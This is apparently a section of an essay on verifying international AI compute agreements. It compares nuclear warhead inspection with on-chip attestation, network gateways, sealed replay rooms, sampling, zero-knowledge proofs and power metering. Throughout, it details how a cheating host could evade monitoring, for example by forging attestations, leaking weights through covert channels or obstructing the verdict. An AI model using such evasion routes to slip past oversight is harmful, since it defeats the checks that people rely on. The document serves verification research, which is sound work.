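### The manufacturer's key and the host's building

Attestation convinces an inspector only if the inspector trusts the manufacturer. A manufacturer working with the host could certify a key held in ordinary software rather than in a chip, and the software could then sign whatever the host wanted. If China inspected an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, it would have to consider whether the US government had arranged for Nvidia to do this. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre with the same chips, China would worry that they contained a hidden function for American intelligence. *Verifying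 International Agreements on AI* names untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security problems facing on-chip mechanisms, and adds that insecure chips may need replacing.

Even if the manufacturer is honest, the host could tamper with the chips. They may stay in its building for years, which gives it last private access and plenty of time. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken the protections of commercial trusted execution environments. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

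If a host extracted one chip's private key, it could forge that chip's attestations and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If it obtained the manufacturer's signing key, it could forge attestations for any number of chips that don't exist. Taking sample chips apart may reveal altered circuits, but it can't show whether someone has copied a key. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on the AI chips' own reports by placing network taps on the data centre's connection to the outside world.

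## Where the warhead precedents fail for AI chips

Inspectors never fully escaped the dilemma with warheads, but the engineers who designed their equipment had several advantages. They could build a few simple instruments, keep them separate from the weapon and use each one to answer a fixed question. AI chips offer few of these advantages:

| What warhead verification relied on | Do AI chips supply it? |
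|---|---|
| A fixed question about an object that does not change | No, a chip's work changes all day |
| An instrument separate from the inspected object | No, an on-chip mechanism is part of the object |
| A small number of instruments | No, there are millions of chips |
| Parts simple enough to examine completely | No, not in a leading chip |
| Two sides that could each build their own equipment | Only partly, because few companies make advanced chips |
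| Secrets that are slow to exploit | No, a thief can use a copied model at once |
| Secrets that belong to one government | No, many belong to companies and their customers |

### A changing object with the instrument inside it

Inspectors checking a warhead might test whether a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the result will be the same next month. Inspectors can measure once, seal the container and rely on the seal. A seal on a computer can show that nobody has opened it, but not whether a chip that was running a model for customers at noon is training a new one at one o'clock.

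The mechanism therefore has to keep reporting, and each report is another opportunity to leak information. An information barrier with one light produces 1,000 results if inspectors use it once on each of 1,000 warheads, while a mechanism that reports once an hour produces 8,760 results a year about a single chip.

The question can also go out of date. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) defends near-term monitoring of the amount of computation used in training. But better algorithms could let a developer stay below the agreed limit and still produce a model it was meant to prevent. Some models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without new training. If the parties change the question to keep up, they may have to certify and authenticate the mechanism again.

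Putting the verification instrument inside the chip creates problems for both the host and the inspector. Under START, a host that distrusted a neutron detector could refuse it and keep its missile, but a host that distrusts a mechanism inside its chips may have to give up the chips. The inspector can't take the mechanism home between visits. The host also has many ways to interfere with the mechanism, because it shares a power supply and perhaps firmware with the work it is supposed to monitor, whereas a warhead can affect a detector only through the radiation it emits.

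### Millions of chips from a few companies

START allowed inspectors to store up to three sets of neutron detectors at their arrival airport, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect data centres to hold millions to tens of millions of AI chips. They cite a count of 3.76 million data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023.

Random sampling makes such numbers less daunting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagined a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, in which a serious violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the offending chips, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year if the violation involved 10,000 chips, and 58,000 if it involved 100,000. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already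 examines about 140,000 items a year. If there were only 25 million chips, then by the same formula inspectors would have to examine only about 5,800 a year to detect a violation involving 10,000.

These figures are encouraging if an examination means finding a chip and checking its serial number, but much less so if it means looking for a hidden function. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, whereas a laboratory that takes a chip apart destroys it and may still miss the hidden function.

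A treaty can't easily require a simpler chip either. Warhead instruments could be slow, which is why the 6502 processor, with its 4,237 transistors, was a serious candidate for them. An H100 has about 19 million times as many. Companies buy AI chips for their speed, and a host that switched to chips simple enough to inspect would fall behind its competitors. A separate monitoring device could be much simpler, because it doesn't have to do the AI work.

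The origin of the chips also weakens reciprocity. The United States and Russia each had laboratories that could build radiation detectors and understand the other side's. Harack and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for advanced chips, and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. If American and Chinese data centres both used chips designed by Nvidia, the United States would have better access to the designers whether it was the host or the inspector.

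Britain and Norway dealt with distrust by designing their information barrier together. A joint project on a leading chip would expose manufacturing methods and designs that companies such as TSMC and Nvidia guard closely. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist.

Inspectors can count chips more easily because few factories make them. Baker notes that uranium sources and nuclear facilities are more widely scattered. But an inspector could have a good estimate of how many chips exist and still have little reason to trust what is inside them.

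### Secrets that a rival can use at once

According to Baker, obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon. A state that stole a warhead design would still need the material and the factories to build the warhead. But someone who copied an AI model's weights could run the model the same day on a small number of chips, and the owner might not notice, because copying leaves the original in place.

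The comparison favours AI in one respect, because model weights lose value as better models appear, while a warhead design may stay in service for decades. Algorithms are the greater worry, because they leak much faster than weights and a rival with enough chips could use a stolen algorithm immediately.

Governments also have less authority over these secrets. The United States and Britain could agree to share warhead data because the data belonged to them. Neither can as easily agree to reveal a company's trade secrets or patient records held in a data centre. Daley adds that the same group of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector checking one activity could learn about the others.

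The IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear plants are a better precedent for AI chips than warhead verification is. Many of the plants belong to companies, and Baker recounts that governments feared industrial espionage when they negotiated the rules. Japan pressed for especially strict limits on disclosure. Nuclear-weapon states volunteered their commercial plants for inspection to ease fears that other countries' industries would be disadvantaged. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated case of improper disclosure since 1970. A careful spy would have left no evidence, but states evidently found the risk acceptable. The inspectors had an easier task, though, because they could measure nuclear material without learning much about how a company produced it.

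### What carries over

Random checks work for chips and records as well as for detectors, provided the inspector can recognise a violation. Joint testing is also useful and can start before governments agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes similar work on AI in much shorter cycles. Companies, government agencies and independent scientists would test what each system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

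The main idea behind the information barrier, separating the agreed answer from the raw data, also carries over. Daley extends it to a whole monitoring system under the name "filterability". The host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed, without trusting inspectors to ignore the rest. Daley calls it conjecture whether this would work for advanced AI computing against a hostile state.

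Verification can also grow in stages. The IAEA's first system covered only research reactors, and over the 1960s it expanded to all the nuclear facilities a state declared. In 1991, investigators discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones, and the agency then gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. Baker recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that the parties can easily strengthen. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for use in AI verification. A public database of news, research and company announcements could start soon, but compulsory lists of data-centre hardware would need an authority that could demand them.

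### Where AI is easier

Nobody can repeat a measurement on a warhead after its owner has dismantled it, but a computer can record its work and another computer can rerun it. The host can give the inspector a hash commitment for each job, which fixes the program and data without revealing them. The inspector later chooses some jobs at random, and the host supplies their programs and data to a protected computer, which checks them against the hashes and reruns the jobs.

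Suppose the host runs 10,000 jobs in a month and 50 of them break the rules. An inspector who checks 500 at random has about a 92% chance of choosing at least one of the 50. This works only if the host commits to every job, so the inspector must also look for jobs that were left out. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing the recorded work with the known number of chips. The more of the chips' capacity the records account for, the less remains for forbidden work, but undeclared chips would escape this check.

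Practice material is also easy to find. Britain and Norway had to begin with cobalt in place of plutonium. Two states developing AI verification could practise on a model with public weights, which is the same kind of object as a secret model.

Inspectors can also walk through a data centre without learning much that is secret. The shape of a warhead is secret, so hosts cover it. But Harack and colleagues think an inspector in a data centre would see little except the building's layout, the equipment and its connections, which are what the inspector came to check. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that visits stay harmless.

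Some of the software methods already work. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Participants could inspect the code together, then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on the kind of protected hardware now available in some AI chips. Harack considers this hardware probably good enough for commercial models but warns against assuming it could withstand attacks by the United States or China.

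### How better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

Even a technically sound system might be unacceptable to one side. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough that the inspecting state would probably detect cheating, but not so much that that state would gain more by exploiting the information, in an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the agreement.

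In their model, an agreement with inspections is possible only if *L* ≤ *H*, where *L* is the lowest level of openness that would deter the host from cheating and *H* is the highest level that is safe for the host. If openness revealed nothing useful except whether the host was complying, *H* would have no limit and an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States don't need inspections if satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough.

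Iraq is their clearest example of the two requirements conflicting. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors could not investigate the office thoroughly without learning how to reach him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

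The INF Treaty shows how states can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go, and restrictions on CargoScan protected the details of permitted missiles.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find out where this conflict is worst. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely each technology is used. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but nuclear technology has relatively few uses, so inspections reveal little about anything else. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into a "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail. AI chips seem to belong there, because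 the same chips serve civilian and military purposes throughout the economy. Harack and colleagues object that this kind of analysis did not consider computing methods that can check private data without revealing it.

Daley worries that such methods may not be enough, because AI also improves the inspector's ability to analyse whatever it receives. In Daley's example, a treaty requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. An inspector could learn something about a laboratory's schedule from routine reports alone, and could infer more by combining them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The inspector could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better software.

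In Daley's account, this starts a loop:

1. The host fears what an inspector could infer, so it provides less data.
2. With less data, the inspector is less certain that the host is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the host's original fear.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis can lower both the minimum openness the inspector needs and the maximum the host can safely allow. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, the inspector needs at least 40 and the host can allow 60. New software lets the inspector manage with 30, but it also extracts so much from each report that the host can now allow only 25. An agreement that was possible before is now impossible, because the inspector needs more openness than the host can allow.

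By the same reasoning, better monitoring can help if it lowers the inspector's requirement more than the host's limit. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites with making the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. Daley's historical examples show that governments disagree about how much uncertainty to accept, but none shows a better instrument causing negotiations to fail. The loop is a plausible risk for AI rather than an established pattern.

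How serious the dilemma is depends partly on domestic politics. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable risk. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics causes trouble mainly because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy sceptics are usually too dangerous to accept. If so, a mechanism that revealed only whether a country was complying would remove much of the opposition. Daley, however, expects some opponents to keep finding new doubts regardless. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible.

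Daley's proposals are meant only to slow the loop. Besides filterability, they include testing possible cheating methods against scenarios agreed in advance, repeating the tests independently, and publishing the uncertainty ranges. An opponent could still raise a new objection, but would have to answer the existing evidence.

### The more hopeful case

Baker lists the objections that arose in nuclear negotiations and argues that, with enough preparation, AI verification does not have to face worse ones. States disclosed the locations of their missile bases, let foreign inspectors near secret equipment and paid for thousands of inspections a year. The strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has no known major failure, although few states tried to cheat while these systems operated.

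But none of those systems had to confirm that an object was a warhead, so they mostly avoided the dilemma that an on-chip mechanism would face. Baker's conclusion also depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. The nuclear record is good evidence that governments would accept such methods, but it isn't evidence that engineers will find them.

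Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and training spread across many small data centres. Yet they are pessimistic about adding new mechanisms to AI chips, for many of the same reasons that the warhead precedents fail. They hope to rely largely on protections that some chips already have and on separate equipment around the chips. That equipment would not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build it together or examine it afterwards.

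## Verifying AI data centres without a chip both sides trust

The dilemma's second premise is that one device serves both parties. Warhead inspectors could not easily avoid sharing a device. Sandia's plan to run the inspector's firmware on the host's hardware, for example, still left the inspector dependent on the host's chip. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid a shared computer in AI data centres. The host and the inspector each bring their own computers, which check each other's output, and the only parts that both must trust are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

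The host can check the output of the inspector's computer without knowing what is inside the machine, because computers can copy data exactly. Two computers that calculate the hash of the same file must get the same result, whereas two radiation detectors in front of the same warhead give slightly different readings. If the inspector's computer sends out anything other than that hash, the host can see the difference.

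### A gateway on every link

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed putting a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. A host could still do forbidden work inside the building, but it would have trouble getting the results out unnoticed. The inspector would receive only hashes of the traffic, while the host would keep the traffic and have to produce any part of it on request.

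A chatbot's answer would leave the data centre in five steps:

1. **Coin flip.** Network packets contain some arbitrary numbers, which a dishonest host could choose so that they spelled out a message. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither party controls. Each party's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the two, writing 1 where their binary digits differ and 0 where they match, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If either party chose at random, the result is random.
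2. **Cleaning.** A processor called an active warden inserts the random numbers, sets unused space to zero, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message. Both parties can check its output.
3. **Hashing.** The inspector's processor calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. **Retiming.** The host's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on with its own laser, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light.
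5. **Comparison.** Optical splitters copy the hashes before and after the fourth step. The host compares the first copy with its own calculation, and the inspector's processor uses the second to confirm that the host changed nothing.

The cleaning matters because small choices add up. If a host opened 1,000 connections a second and chose between two port numbers for each, it could send about 10 megabytes a day through those choices.

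A splitter divides the light in a fibre and has no electronics. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibres. Cankaya suggests in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* making these parts easy to swap, so that either party could take one to a laboratory at short notice. Teardown works much better on glass than on a processor, and because a splitter has no chip, nobody has to rule out the chip tampering that the Oxford survey of semiconductor manufacturing describes.

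The inspector's processor may receive customers' questions and the model's answers in readable form. The host can accept this only because it sees everything the processor sends out. As with attestation, the host must also make sure that the inspector can't work out the data by hashing every likely version and looking for a match. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable wrapper, the inspector would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try, but hashing 100 packets together makes guessing infeasible.

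The equipment should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 AI chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 200 bytes when sent individually, so the traffic comes to 40 gigabytes a second. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash data at that rate. Storing a year of traffic would take about 45,000 hard drives, which would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

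### One record in the sealed room

The hashes fix what passed through the gateway but don't show whether it was allowed. For that, Cankaya proposes a sealed evaluation room inside the host's data centre. If the inspector challenges a hash that covers a chatbot's answer, the check would go as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The request enters through a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.
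2. **Data.** The host supplies the original traffic, the model's weights and the settings it used.
3. **Copies.** Splitters send the same data to three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters come from different supply chains. Each checks that the traffic matches the hash.
4. **Rerun.** Each cluster runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
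5. **Screening.** Software checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
6. **Agreement.** The clusters compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless all three agree.
7. **Release.** The verdict leaves through the same kind of retiming and splitting as the gateway's hashes. If the record is in order, the room might release only the hash that the inspector challenged.

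The fourth step needs powerful AI chips, which nobody can fully examine. Each cluster therefore has a small, simple computer that controls a fast, untrusted chip. The simple computer gives the chip the question and the model but withholds the host's recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't just repeat it.

The room is an information barrier that could be as small as three server racks. It needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre because it holds the inspector's programmable computer next to readable copies of the weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The computer can send one bit by failing on purpose, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

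Requiring all three clusters to agree protects the host, but it also lets a dishonest host obstruct verification by programming its own cluster to reject every finding of a violation. The inspector would then learn only that the clusters disagreed, which would start an investigation but not settle it.

### How many records to check

The inspector doesn't need to check everything. The formula for random chip teardowns also works for records. If a fraction *p* are false, *k* checks find at least one with probability

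1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of the records are false, each check has a 0.999 chance of missing them. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching the host. The figures for other numbers of checks are:

| Records checked | 1% are false | 0.1% are false | 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
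| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

As with chips, these chances hardly depend on the total number of requests, but a small fraction of a very large total can still be many requests. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. If 0.001% of those were forbidden, that would be 170,000 requests, yet 3,200 checks would have only about a 3% chance of finding one that day. If the host kept this up for 100 days, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 96%. Sampling is therefore good at catching large or persistent violations but could easily miss a few dangerous requests.

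The formula also assumes that checking a false record always detects it. If the screening software detects only half of them, the 96% in the first example falls to 80%. Rerunning the work can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, but deciding whether the answer was for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, and the software may get it wrong.

### A cheat who wants to stay hidden

Cankaya argues that a 96% chance of detection is enough here because a state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to stay in it. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It will cheat only if the expected gain is greater than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. If a secret training run is worth 10 to a government and exposure would lose it 50, a 30% chance of detection gives an expected loss of 15, so the run isn't worth the risk. At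 10%, the expected loss is only 5, so the government would gain by cheating.

The inspector's job is much easier if we assume that the attacker wants to stay undetected. Such an attacker has to get past every safeguard on every attempt, rather than trying openly as often as it likes. It can still rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment.

The assumption is less safe for a government that is ready to leave the agreement, because it would lose little if exposed. At Votkinsk in 1990, Soviet officials took railcars out in full view of the American inspectors. The host also has more to fear from a single successful theft or deception than the inspector does, since an inspector that stole a valuable algorithm would still benefit from it after being caught.

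Deterrence also weakens if a cheat can blame a malfunction. A failed check might mean that the host lied, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit or that the software misjudged an unusual case. If one honest record in 10,000 failed because of a fault, an inspector checking 3,200 a day would get a false alarm about every three days. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. In the exercise at Jülich, a frozen camera and a faulty terminal spoiled an inspection that involved no known cheating.

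Repeating the check would help, because a fault in the evaluation room would probably not recur. But if the fault occurred during the original work, the record would fail the check every time. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. The working paper does not specify that procedure, which may be harder to negotiate than the equipment.

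### Running the work again exactly

Many of these false alarms could come from rounding. AI chips round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a computer that adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million gets 0, because it rounds the 1 away. If it subtracts 100 million from 100 million and then adds 1, it gets 1. A chip may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once, and the small differences in the results can change which word a model chooses.

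An inspector could tolerate small mismatches, but that would let a dishonest host hide some data in its model's answers. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a good statistical check limits the hidden data to about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes that every chip is busy serving customers and that the host controls all the answers. Data hidden in answers is by far the largest leak they expect to remain after cleaning. The next largest leak they quantify, through faked hardware failures, would carry about a kilobit a day.

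Exact replay would close this channel. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the host records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has written software that imitates the rounding of an AI chip and tried it on Qwen3 4B, a small public model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. These results make exact replay of answers look achievable, but Cankaya's software is slow, and nobody has yet combined it with a gateway in a working data centre.

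### A data centre both sides have verified

Harack and colleagues proposed moving the checks to a neutral data centre that the host and inspector would build, maintain and guard together. The host's own data centre would produce hash commitments, either through trusted execution environments in the AI chips or through separate network equipment. The host would later reveal selected data inside the neutral centre, where approved programs would test it. Both parties would get the results, and the centre would delete the data.

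This keeps the second premise, because both parties rely on the same hardware, which they would have to inspect together and monitor continuously. But Harack and colleagues also ask whether the host, the inspector and a third party could each supply a separate system to make the commitments, with an alarm if the results differed. Cankaya later proposed a similar arrangement.

The two designs also differ in where confidential data go. Cankaya prefers a room in each data centre so that the data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. This means guarding many rooms, any of which might leak. A few neutral centres would be easier to guard and would give neither side a home advantage. But the host's data would have to be sent there, and the country where a centre stood could seize it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers'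 memory without the other's consent.

Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once, but they say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Their report says that if results are ambiguous, human assessors could examine the disputed data and send out a single yes or no. Because nobody can wipe the assessors' memories, they might afterwards have to avoid working for any government or AI company for years or, in an extreme case, live in isolation.

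### Proving the work mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of a computation would avoid putting the host's data on an inspector's computer. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with such proofs if they became practical. A proof takes seconds at most to check but much longer to produce.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the current costs:

| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Hardware |
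|---|---|---|
| A model with 13 billion weights processing 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes | One Nvidia A100 |
| One step of fine-tuning a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | One Nvidia A100 |
| A model with 31 billion weights generating text | 1 second per 53 tokens | One Nvidia H100 |

The fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The last figure comes from the company Attestable and is equivalent to about a twentieth of the time per token of the first. The systems run on different hardware and offer different levels of security, so Xia and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Memory is another limit, because the prover must account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. One of their fine-tuning tests, on a model with 13 billion weights, needed more than 40 gigabytes of chip memory but ran on a chip with 80.

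At the rates in the table, a host could prove only a sample of its work. Using the first figure, Cankaya calculates that one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. A host that set aside 100 of its 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000. If the inspector chose the requests at random and every proof was valid, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the host might need 1,000 chips, only 0.5% of its total.

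Rounding is again the obstacle, because most proof systems use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. A proof may therefore describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still unsolved.

### What a power meter can rule out

The methods described so far check work that left a record. An inspector could look for unrecorded work by measuring the chips' electricity use with an external meter.

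*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power meter would fail to rule out. The result is a fraction of the work the machine could do at full speed using the type of arithmetic the host had declared. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case upper limit of 1.16, which can exceed 1 because a chip performs some types of arithmetic faster than others. Experiments confirmed that at least 0.41 is physically possible. A meter alone is weak evidence because the energy needed for one operation varies too much.

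The limit falls to 0.059 under the tightest conditions, which require the inspector to rerun the declared work knowing how fast the host's chips ran, the hidden work to resemble one of two AI calculations that the team measured, and the chips' background power use to stay within a narrower range. If the same figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the inspector still couldn't rule out hidden work equal to the full output of 5,900 of them. Inspectors also have no reliable way yet to observe the chips' speed, so 0.059 shows what a meter might contribute in future. A meter could still support other checks by making very large discrepancies harder to explain.

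### Hidden sites, guards and training runs

None of this equipment can find a data centre that the host hasn't declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats it as a separate task. Three of the six verification layers it describes depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These could help find a hidden site, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are. Better monitoring of declared sites might give a host that wants to cheat more reason to build an undeclared one.

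The designs also depend on physical guarding. The inspector's processors would be in the host's building for years, which brings back the problem of last private access. The host could defeat the system if it could replace the inspector's equipment unnoticed or run a cable around the gateway. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters, with random inspections of the splitters and sensors. The permanent posts at Votkinsk and Magna are a partial precedent, though inspectors there watched missiles leaving a gate and would have far more to monitor inside a data centre.

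Signals could also escape by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such channels below about a kilobit a second with filters and jamming, because blocking them completely is unrealistic. That rate is far too slow to steal a large model's weights, but a short result could leak in minutes. Existing filters that are good enough are mostly assembled by hand in small numbers.

Guarding doesn't remove the need for chips that each side can trust on its own. Cankaya proposes that each party distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home. The United States and China could probably meet that standard for simple processors. A country without chip factories would have to rely on an ally's factories, much as most members of a multinational inspection team would have to rely on another state's detector.

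Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway mainly to check how chips answer requests, and training is harder to check. When chips answer requests, the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred chips, with each question and answer crossing its boundary. A training run may keep thousands of chips busy for weeks while little data crosses the boundary of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal networks, but the networks carry so much data that the taps might have to record random samples. Rerunning part of the training could also occupy far more chips than rerunning an answer.

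A host might instead divide the training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues therefore want verification to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If every site had a gateway, the traffic between sites would leave more evidence than training inside a single building. Finding all the sites would be difficult, however, because small ones are easier to hide.

### What engineers have built

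As of the June 2026 paper, the gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated the cleaning step in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than their example data centre would need. But others have built most of the parts. Researchers at Rice University built a cleaner that could handle 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps to record trades, though neither system was designed to withstand two hostile governments.

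The later working paper reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has assessed several kinds of network tap and run early tests of ways to confirm that a computer's memory has been wiped. Nobody had yet built a cleaner with its logic fixed in a programmable chip, a design Cankaya considers safer than the reprogrammable switch used at Rice. Cankaya presents the whole system as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

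Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a first demonstration. It would need only one AI server, a gateway and a second server to rerun the work. This setup would be a fair test of the hashing, cleaning and replay, and attackers could then try to defeat it. The demonstration would show much less about whether two rival states could guard thousands of cables in a working data centre for years.
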